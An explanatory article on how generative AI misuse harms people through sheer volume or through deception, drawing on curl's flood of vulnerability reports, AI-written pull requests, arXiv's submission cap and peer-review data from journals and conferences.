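# Harm from volume and harm from deception in the misuse of generative AI

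## Two kinds of harm and how to tell them apart

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, usually from a short written instruction. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write a page of fluent prose in seconds at almost no cost, and related models can do the same for a song, a voice or a face. People have misused these tools to file worthless security reports, pose as company executives on video calls and fill search results with unwanted pages. Public discussion often groups such cases under one word, such as "misinformation" or "slop" (low-value AI material produced in bulk, whether or not it is false). But the cases do harm in two different ways, through volume and through deception, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

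Volume harm comes from the number of items that arrive, and it would remain even if every item were true and accurately labeled. Deception harm happens because someone believes something false, and a single item can cause it.

### Two tests

Two tests separate harm caused by volume and harm caused by deception. The truth test is whether the harm would remain if every item were true and labeled as AI-made. The single-item test is whether the harm would remain if the sender had sent only one item. "True" here applies to who is speaking and how many people are speaking, as well as to the wording, since a message can be accurate in every sentence and still come from someone other than the apparent sender.

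Job applications are a clear case of volume harm. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a 45 percent rise in applications on LinkedIn in a single year, which many observers attribute largely to generative AI. Suppose that every applicant is real, every claim accurate and every letter labelled. A recruiter with six hundred letters and one afternoon still cannot read them all, though a single letter would be no trouble. The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, have been through something like the truth test, because they still received too many AI-written security reports after the reports went from false to true.

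In the clearest cases of deception harm, the answers are the opposite. An employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that pass for a real person or event. One call was enough, and an honest label on the screen would have exposed the fraud. The deception was about who was speaking, as it is in the AI-made videos in which British politicians seem to announce fines for eating the wrong food. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) classes these videos as "imposter content".

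Some harms disappear under either test. For example, a lobbyist might send a regulator two thousand letters under invented names, each setting out a defensible opinion, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that two thousand people care about the matter. Signing every letter honestly would prevent that false belief, and a single letter would hardly have created it. This is astroturfing, which makes a few senders look like many independent people, and it counts as deception harm even though it needs numbers to work. The same letters also take the regulator's staff days to read, and would take just as long if they were signed honestly. Because one incident can contain both kinds of harm, the tests apply to each harm separately.

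Some harms depend on neither volume nor deception. A sexual image of a real woman, made without her consent, humiliates her even if only one copy exists and the caption says that AI produced it. Safeguards against volume or deception will mostly fail to prevent this harm.

### What cheap generation changes

Every message takes time, skill and money to produce and submit, and takes the receiver time to read, check and answer. The effort of sending used to spare receivers some of this work, because a person who had to spend an evening on a letter to a journal or a court sent few of them. Generative AI has cut that evening to a minute or so, but receivers still read at the same speed.

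Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Simon compared the problem to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce. He added that the recipient bears most of the cost, so the real cost of a newspaper includes the hours spent reading it as well as the subscription. Half a century later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe institutions that AI-written text has overwhelmed in this way.

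Making content easy to generate also destroys a kind of evidence called a costly signal, which shows quality or commitment because it is hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in 1973, arguing that a signal is informative when good candidates can produce it more easily than poor ones, so that only the good ones find it worth the trouble. A cover letter that addresses the details of a particular job used to be such a signal.

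In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely written applications matched job posts on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them. Before language models came into wide use, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. In a simulated market where applications carried no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

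That simulation removes the signal completely, so its result is near the pessimistic end. Cui and colleagues studied what employers did after April 2023, when the site gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the button, since employers could not tell the two apart. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead. The economists found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the months their data cover. Reputation scores therefore seem to have been a workable substitute, though they may favour established workers over newcomers.

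Letters on Freelancer.com can lose their value as a signal without anyone lying, but this kind of loss contributes to both harm from volume and harm from deception. Readers with too many letters used to be able to set the careless ones aside after a glance. Without that signal they have to read each letter properly, so the time spent on each letter may rise along with the number of letters. In a fraud, the lost signal is evidence of identity. Until recently, a familiar voice on the phone or a live face on a screen was very hard to fake, and people had good reason to trust it.

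### The arithmetic of a queue

The harm done by a given number of items depends on the receiver's handling capacity, the number of items it can deal with in a given period. If a team can handle five items a day and four arrive each day, an item takes a full day on average from arrival to finished answer, even though the team appears to have spare capacity.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives this result from the simplest textbook model of a queue. Items arrive at random at an average rate λ, the team deals with them one at a time at an average rate μ, and handling times also vary at random. The average time from arrival to answer is then 1/(μ − λ), which for this team is 1/(5 − 4), or one day. The team works on the item for only a fifth of that day. The item waits for the rest because arrivals bunch. When seven come in on one day, the team falls behind, and it cannot recover the hours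 it spent idle on a day when two came in. If arrivals and handling times were perfectly regular, no item would wait.

| Items arriving per day (capacity: 5) | Average number of items in hand | Average days from arrival to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 4.9 | 49 | 10 |
| 6 | grows by about 1 a day | no stable average |

When arrivals rise from four a day to four and a half, the load increases by an eighth and the delay doubles. Above capacity the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. At six arrivals a day the backlog grows by one item every day, so after a hundred working days about a hundred items are waiting, and a new arrival has twenty days of work ahead of it.

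This calculation does not depend on whether the items are true, unless false items take longer to check. The receiver's loss also depends on the valid share, the fraction of incoming items worth acting on. If that share is one in ten and the team works in order of arrival, the one valid report waits the same twenty days as the other nine.

A team can protect its waiting times by checking each item less closely. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking time per manuscript falls roughly as 1/k unless somebody adds screening. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which volume exceeds capacity for so long that review becomes nominal. Volume harm then starts to produce deception harm, because false items get through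 the nominal checks.

The receiver can also use AI, which changes the work of handling each item. This shortens the wait only if capacity grows by more than arrivals do. Suppose that AI screening raises the team's capacity from five items a day to six, while easier generation raises arrivals from four a day to five. The average time to an answer is still one day, because it depends only on the gap between the two rates. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reaches the same condition in a fuller model of journal review, where AI shortens the delay only if it saves more human work than the extra submissions create. Simon set a similar condition for computers in 1971, writing that a new system relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces.

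### The arithmetic of deception

Harm from deception is calculated differently. The expected loss is the number of people reached, times the chance that each believes the message, times the loss if they do. Suppose a forged payment order goes to one accountant, who has a 5 percent chance of believing it and can transfer 20 million dollars. The expected loss is 1 million dollars. Now suppose a fake investment advertisement reaches a million people, and one in a thousand believes it and loses 500 dollars. The expected loss is 500,000 dollars, half that of the single forged order.

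Harm from deception does not depend on exceeding a capacity limit, so there is no safe level below which a few more messages do almost no harm. The first forged order is as dangerous as the fiftieth. Generative AI increases this harm mainly by making messages more believable, through a convincing voice or a message fitted to its target. Its effect on reach is less certain, because people may not watch the extra videos it produces. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) calls the relation between the scale of production and the ability to reach an audience "complex and nonlinear".

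The multiplication suits fraud, where each victim's loss is separate from the others. It suits riots and elections less well, because a false belief may have no effect there until enough people hold it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues include that threshold in a model with three questions. Does the claim leave people with a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular consequence? Are those people able and motivated to act on it? They applied the model to 112 false or misleading items that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had examined between January 2025 and March 2026, all with a confirmed or suspected AI element.

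Of these, 46 had a substantive potential for harm and 66 had little or none. In 24 of the 66, too few people believed the claim; in 19, the topic was inconsequential; in 17, the inaccuracy was narrow; and in the last six, the believers lacked the means or the motive to act. So a low value for one factor was enough to make a falsehood mostly harmless, as expected from the sum. The figures do not give a rate for AI falsehoods in general, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, it reached an unequivocal verdict on the use of AI in only 33 cases, and the model assesses potential rather than observed harm.

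### What researchers have measured

There is much less evidence of observed harm. For the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Over a third expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory surveys or experiments that tested whether people could tell AI-made content from human work, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether exposure affected their memory. These outcomes concern only the early steps of deception, since a person who mistakes a synthetic face for a real one has not yet lost anything. None of the nine measured how a large volume of items affects the people who must deal with them.

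Harm from volume should be easier to measure than harm from deception. Journal editors and software maintainers can see how many items arrived, how long each one waited and how many were any good. To measure deception, a researcher has to know what people would have believed without the message. Fraud is the main exception, because victims report how much money they lost, and police counts of those reports from long before generative AI provide a baseline. The Freelancer.com studies, which appeared after the period the Carnegie review covers, draw on millions of real applications in a working market.

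*Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of 224 papers on AI in computing education, found that many of the reported harms lacked sufficient empirical support, which suggests that this gap is not limited to research on misinformation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. It counted 16,076 posts on fraud and impersonation, 14,929 on deepfake abuse, 12,623 on content flooding and slop, and 2,087 on political disinformation.

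These are complaints from a site whose users are younger, more male and more American than the general public, and a post gives little indication of how large a loss was. Still, flooding drew six times as many posts as political disinformation, which is far more prominent in the papers Carnegie reviewed. Rowe and colleagues place flooding under the heading "Misleading Content, Media Manipulation, and Deception", but they mostly describe tired searchers and human work that has become hard to find, which are volume harms.

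## Vulnerability reports to curl: from false to true, and still too many

Programmers use curl to transfer data over the internet and build its code into their own software. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain copies, perhaps thirty billion in all by the project's estimate. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years with a small group of maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it. A mistake in curl could expose many machines to attack, so the project asks anyone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, to report it. Stenberg has published counts of them for years, including the years in which AI tools changed the reports.

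### What one check involves

Seven maintainers check the reports. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that the others might have only three hours a week for it. For most of the period, the reports came through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report vulnerabilities to companies and software projects. From April 2019, curl also offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for each confirmed vulnerability, from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one.

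*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles a vulnerability report. Someone on the team usually replies within an hour. Several members then read the relevant code, run the reporter's example and question the reporter, which takes from hours to several days. If the flaw is real, they decide how severe it is, write a patch and trace the change that introduced the mistake. They also publish an advisory under a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for thirty minutes to three hours each, or one and a half to twelve hours of work in total.

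### From invented flaws to real ones

In the bounty's first five and a half years, the team received 477 reports, about six a month. Of these, 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. The bad reports did little damage at that stage, because most were so poor that the team could dismiss them in a few minutes. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and the earlier posts collected with it explain that a long, well-written report that turned out to be wrong took much more time. The team treats security as its top priority, so it had to stop other work until someone found the error.

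In 2025 language models made such reports easy to produce. The team received about two reports a week in the first half of the year and three or four a week by September, and fewer than one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of submissions were recognisable AI slop, and he suspected AI in many of the others. His slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyse one example. The function named as the cause did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter's record of a debugging session was made up.

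Such reports seldom fooled the maintainers, who could check every claim against the code, but they did fool some of the people who sent them. Stenberg thought that many reporters sincerely believed they were helping, because they had trusted an AI tool. The maintainers lost hours of work and some of their motivation. In one week of July 2025, they checked eight such reports.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also left HackerOne for the reporting tool on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. It received only eight reports during its month there, and one was a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of February 27, 2026. But GitHub's tool sent the full text of confidential reports by email and gave the team no way to publish rejected ones. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty,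 and new reports began to arrive at once.

These reports were mostly accurate. By late April, slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same thing. curl's own rules could not have caused the change in all those projects, so better AI tools are the likelier explanation.

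Better reports did not lighten the maintainers' workload. In one 24-hour period in May they received 18 reports, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of May 18, 2026. They refused all reports in July. The rate was still low in mid-August, but by early October the project had 22 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced. Then, over a weekend in October and the days after it, about ten reports arrived every day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of October 24, 2026. From October 26 the project required people to report minor flaws in public, and it cut the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that one contributor could have open at a time to two.

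### Hours per real vulnerability

When a larger share of reports is valid, the team spends less time per real vulnerability, but its total load can still grow if enough additional reports arrive. Suppose that each report takes the team two hours in total. If 5 percent of reports are valid, the team checks an average of 20 for every real vulnerability, which takes 40 hours. If 16 percent are valid, it checks 6.25, which takes 12.5 hours.

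| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Valid share | 5% | 16% |
| Hours of checking a week | 7 | 14 |
| Hours per real vulnerability | 40 | 12.5 |
| Real vulnerabilities found | one in six weeks | about one a week |

On these figures, the team finds more than three times as many real vulnerabilities per hour of checking in spring 2026 as it did in 2025, because a larger share of the reports are valid. But it needs twice as many hours, because it receives more reports.

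At ten reports a day, the same assumption gives 140 hours of work a week. If Stenberg spent an entire 50-hour week on reports and each of his six colleagues gave the three hours he mentioned, the team would have 68 hours. The backlog would grow every week, even if every report were valid.

Two hours per report is near the bottom of Stenberg's range, and using the same figure for both years is probably wrong. The team can reject a report about a nonexistent function once someone has searched the code for it, whereas a real flaw needs a patch and an advisory. According to the October slides, each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. If reports in 2026 took four hours each, the weekly load would have quadrupled to 28 hours. The team would then have spent 25 hours per real vulnerability, still less than in 2025.

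This calculation counts only vulnerabilities as valid, which understates how useful the new reports are. In 2026, about another 43 percent of reports described ordinary bugs, compared with 19 percent in the bounty's early years. The share of reports that found a vulnerability or a bug in curl therefore rose from about a third to nearly three fifths. Some of the rest are duplicates, because several people now run similar tools over the same code.

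Senders' costs, by contrast, have fallen. Stenberg quotes an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each came to $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan, not counting the cost of any fixes.

### What the maintainers tried

In May 2025 the project began to ask every reporter whether they had used AI, and those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. In the announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Stenberg said that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. The valid share stayed below 5 percent for the rest of the year. Honest answers would have helped the maintainers decide which reports to distrust, but careless reporters could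 lie, and the maintainers still had to check each report. By October 2026 even honest answers would not have helped, because, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI.

The same announcement promised an instant ban for anyone who sent slop. Bans failed because accounts are free, so a banned reporter could return under another name, and because there were always more reporters. HackerOne's reputation scores, which fall when a project rejects a report, had the same weakness because they deterred only people with a score worth protecting.

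The project also tried ridicule. Stenberg published a list of 21 slop reports in July 2025, and in its January 2026 policy the project promised to keep mocking offenders in public. He gives no figures separating the effect of ridicule from that of the bans, but slop was still arriving that winter. Ridicule is unlikely to deter someone who has a disposable account or who believes the report is correct.

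There is better evidence that ending the bounty worked. February's eight reports were about half the 2025 pace, and after March the invented ones almost disappeared. But around the same time, the project had moved to GitHub, where some reporters may not have known to look, and AI tools were getting better. The role of money is also unclear. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of curl's problem but does not know why curl suffered more than the others. The number of accurate reports rose above the 2025 level even though there was no longer a reward.

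He considered charging reporters a small fee, which would have directly raised the cost of sending a report, but decided against it. Handling payments and refunds across many countries would have created extra work, and the fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

The July pause worked because it stopped the intake of reports. Under the terms in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the HackerOne form closed from 1 July to 3 August and the team ignored emailed reports, but customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. Stenberg reported afterwards that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing proposed features and fixing gaps in the documentation. No emergency arose, and no company bought a support contract to get cover for the month. He did not yet know whether attackers had used the time. A pause gives maintainers a rest but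 leaves the flaws in the code, and the October surge came less than three months after the form reopened.

The curl project now handles minor flaws in public to try to raise its capacity. Reporters file anything of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help judge and fix it, while high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He concedes that each report still takes as much work and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit each minor flaw.

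An early trial of the new arrangement came on 5 November. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a service that scans important open-source projects for flaws, and curl had asked to join. The service's first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and the suggested fix for the last would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's own maintainers "worked fiercely" to reach these verdicts, and eleven of the bugs still needed fixing when he published the results. The work therefore seems to have stayed with the same few people, though about two weeks is a short time to attract volunteers.

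The team also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and now classes more of the far-fetched problems as plain bugs, which need no CVE number or advisory. Of all the measures, this one is most likely to reduce the work on an accurate report.

### Why the team cannot ignore accurate reports

Opponents of AI often advise the maintainers to discard any report that a model helped write. Stenberg replies that most of these reports are correct, and that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because of who or what found it would harm curl's users. The maintainers also have a reputation to protect, and some of them sell support contracts that include secure releases.

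Even minor flaws are hard to ignore. The team has discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, Stenberg expects someone else to issue one, and the project would then have to respond anyway.

The reports have made curl safer. By November 2026 Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year, whereas in 2024 he had put the usual number at about twelve a year. One of the 2026 flaws was among the worst in a long time. A malicious server could use it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to that server, although this required such particular conditions that a crash was more likely. Luna Tong at Anthropic found the flaw with the scanner, and the team brought a release forward to 14 October to fix it.

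Most of the new findings are much less serious. Many depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg has said that curl may leave the scanning service if its findings stay this trivial. Still, the flaws were in the code before anyone reported them and attackers can run similar tools, so a project that stopped reading reports would be relying on attackers not to look for flaws.

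### Pull requests in other projects

Pull requests put the same pressure on other open-source projects, because a maintainer has to review each one before it goes into the code. In January 2026 Stenberg thought curl was fairly safe from this, because about 200 automatic jobs test every proposed change before a person looks at it. By October the project had seen a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what their own AI agent had written. Automatic tests can catch broken code, but a person still has to decide whether the change is worth having.

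Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 from 76 projects. The earliest dated from July 2024. Monthly numbers stayed below ten until the summer of 2025, reached 50 that October and peaked at 342 in May 2026. Maintainers accepted only 11. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours, so each may have taken little work by itself.

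Only 13.9 percent of the contributors disclosed from the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6 percent did so when asked. This suggests that curl's disclosure question would not have worked better elsewhere. However, the sample consists of pull requests that maintainers disliked, and people who disclose AI use may also write better ones.

Maintainers called 64 of the changes incorrect fixes and suspected malice in three. Far more were pointless, duplicated someone else's work, broke a project's rules or made no sense to the maintainer. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, which Raskin and colleagues think is consistent with fatigue. Being correct would not have made an unneeded change useful, so much of this harm also comes from volume.

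The study's count is a minimum, since many maintainers reject slop without using the word. Two projects supply about 42 percent of the cases, so the figures are weak evidence about a typical project. Some of the growth may only reflect wider use of the word "slop".

Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours. With this increase, automatic tests that had always started within a minute or two sometimes waited more than seven hours.

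Lamb, who reviews code for the project, used to give every newcomer careful feedback. Learning the system well enough to propose a change took effort, and he took that effort as a signal of commitment. The signal lost its value in the same way that a tailored cover letter did. He now puts as much effort into a review as he thinks the author put into the change, and he sends more changes back for revision. One such revision cut a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191.

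DataFusion also limited contributors who cannot change the code directly to three open pull requests each. GitHub has built similar controls into its site. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026), maintainers have been able since February to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, and since June to cap the number each outsider has open. A later setting restricts who can file issues, the entries in a project's public list of problems and requests.

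These controls limit the number of items, so they address harm from volume regardless of the items' quality. But a per-account cap has the same weakness as a ban, because it does not limit the number of accounts. If 200 new people each open three pull requests, reviewers have 600 more to read. Lamb wrote in December that DataFusion's total was still climbing.

Stricter filters depend on who the sender is, and the objection to them is that they shut out newcomers. Raskin and colleagues found 82 cases in which maintainers cited the author's profile, and on one project a bot flagged accounts partly for being new, as a genuine beginner's account would be. Open-source projects depend on beginners to replace maintainers who leave. When curl published a new version in September 2026, 29 of the 43 people who had written code for it were first-time contributors. A rule that admitted only approved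 collaborators would have turned all 29 away, while a cap of two or three would have let each of them start contributing.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans for signals that would exempt trusted contributors from the limits with less manual work for maintainers. If those signals draw on past contributions, they will help established contributors most and do little for first-time contributors.

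## Papers and preprints: arXiv, journals and their reviewers

Scientific publishing, like the curl project, depends on volunteers to check what others submit, but on a much larger scale. Preprint servers put papers online without peer review. On arXiv, the largest, volunteer moderators check that a submission is research of scholarly interest, but they do not verify its results. Volunteers at journals do more. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, a managing editor checks for plagiarism, then a deputy editor decides whether the paper is worth a specialist's time. A senior editor decides whether to send it to reviewers, who may each spend hours on a report.

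### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years to September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported for arXiv that the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five submissions.

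arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. Its complaint is mostly about the number of low-value papers. Gault (2026) quotes its description of "thin papers of narrow scope", along with dense AI-written ones and sets of papers cut from a single study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

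Review articles, which summarise a field, can cause harm through volume even when they are accurate. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the flood of such articles to an attack that disables a website by sending it too many requests. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022, though not all of the rise is due to AI, since the field itself was growing. In one case, more than five reviews of the same new software standard appeared in about a month. A reader gains little from a fifth accurate summary, but a moderator still has to check it and researchers have to sort through it.

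arXiv tried narrower rules first. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established author to endorse them, whereas an academic email address had been enough before. It then announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This last rule addresses false content, and a careful author of forty thin papers would never break it.

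Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited submitters in every subject to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Despite the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This does not prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without it. But like Apache DataFusion's limit on pull requests, the cap does not restrict how many people can submit. If arXiv applied the rule without exceptions, at least 21,000 people submitted papers in October.

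### What *Organization Science* measured

arXiv's totals do not show which papers AI helped to write, or how good those papers were. *Organization Science* has data on both. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. All four authors are editors of the journal. Submissions were 42 percent higher in the period from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so if AI was already raising submissions then, the comparison understates the increase.

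To estimate how much of the writing was done by AI, the editors ran each abstract through Pangram, a program trained to tell human text from AI text. It scores each one from 0 percent (human) to 100 percent (AI). The economists Jabarian and Imas had found in an independent test that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand. A single paper's score can still be wrong, so the editors reported only overall patterns.

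In the editors' own checks, nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT's release correctly scored as human, wherever their authors worked. The editors then scored the full text of 230 manuscripts and found that a high score for the abstract usually meant a high score throughout, though individual papers varied considerably. Pangram cannot detect AI help with ideas, data analysis or code.

The number of mostly human-written submissions fell after ChatGPT's release, so the growth came from papers with at least some AI-written text. The table shows the outcomes for each group. The last column gives the number of manuscripts per invitation to revise, the usual step before acceptance.

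| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Manuscripts per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

Papers with a little AI text did about as well as papers with almost none, but papers with more than 30 percent AI text did much worse. Those papers made up a quarter of submissions and a third of the papers that editors rejected without review. Editors had to handle about 32 papers from the group with the most AI text to find one worth revising, compared with eight from the group with the least.

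The journal coped by recruiting more editors, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, which kept the load per person steady or reduced it. Even so, some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

The study does not establish that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors whose papers would have been weak without AI may rely on it more, and editors may have judged some authors partly by who they were. The data cannot separate these explanations.

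It is also unclear how much of the 42 percent AI caused. An author who would have written a paper by hand may now write the same paper with AI, which moves it from one group to another without adding a submission. Shorter backlogs or a better reputation could also have attracted more papers.

To test whether career incentives played a part, the editors looked at business schools that had begun publishing more in prestigious journals after 2005, when the University of Texas at Dallas started ranking schools by such publications. They matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, the more responsive schools increased their submissions by about one paper a year more than the others, and the increase came from papers with some AI text. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong weakened the result. The finding fits the idea that AI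 increases submissions most where employers count publications, but the measure of incentives is indirect.

### When good writing stops being a signal

Clear, careful prose used to take effort, so an editor could learn something about a paper from its first page. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues concluded that elaborate language had become an unreliable sign of a paper's merit. The study, whose data ended in June 2024, also found that authors who adopted AI posted 36 percent more preprints than those who did not, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. Galdin and Silbert had earlier found the same loss of a useful signal in tailored job applications.

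In the *Organization Science* data, abstracts with more AI text were less hedged and more specific, but they used longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns. The average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on Flesch Reading Ease in January 2026 than in January 2021. That formula is based on the length of words and sentences and does not measure how well an argument is organised. Confident prose did not lead editors to accept weak papers, and they probably did not know which papers AI had written.

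For now, heavily AI-written prose seems to be a sign of a weaker paper. Gartenberg and colleagues warn that this may change as models get better at writing. Editors would then have to judge every paper on its content, which takes longer.

Reviewers could adapt by paying less attention to presentation. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, so it should be possible to see whether they have. *Certification under Cheap Generation* analyses 150,634 reviews of 38,256 papers from 2024 to 2026, when yearly submissions rose from 7,404 to 19,814. From 2024 to 2025, the balance between substance and presentation moved slightly one way in reviewers' ratings and the other way in acceptance decisions, so the data do not show whether reviewers adapted. A reviewer's general impression of a paper may also influence all three scores.

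### Reviewers who use AI

Conferences have met the growth in submissions partly by recruiting more reviewers. AAAI, a general AI conference, needed more than 28,000 people to handle reviewing for its 2026 meeting, nearly three times as many as the year before. ICML, a machine-learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026 and requires qualified authors to review. Its pool of reviewers therefore grows with the number of papers, although some of the new reviewers have less experience.

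Many reviewers use AI themselves. Pangram's makers estimated that AI had fully written about 21 percent of the official reviews at ICLR 2026, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). At *Organization Science*, more than 30 percent of recent reviews contained some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that those with more AI text were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the editor rejected the paper, probably because editors relied on the human reviews or on their own judgment. That would mean editors did the work that reviewers had skipped to save time.

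At ICLR 2026, scores in human-written reviews also predicted acceptance better than scores in AI-written ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the human scores rank the accepted paper higher 82 percent of the time and the AI scores 71 percent, where guessing would give 50. But the conference used these scores to make its decisions, so if the people deciding discounted reviews that looked AI-written, the human scores would predict the outcome better even if they were no more accurate.

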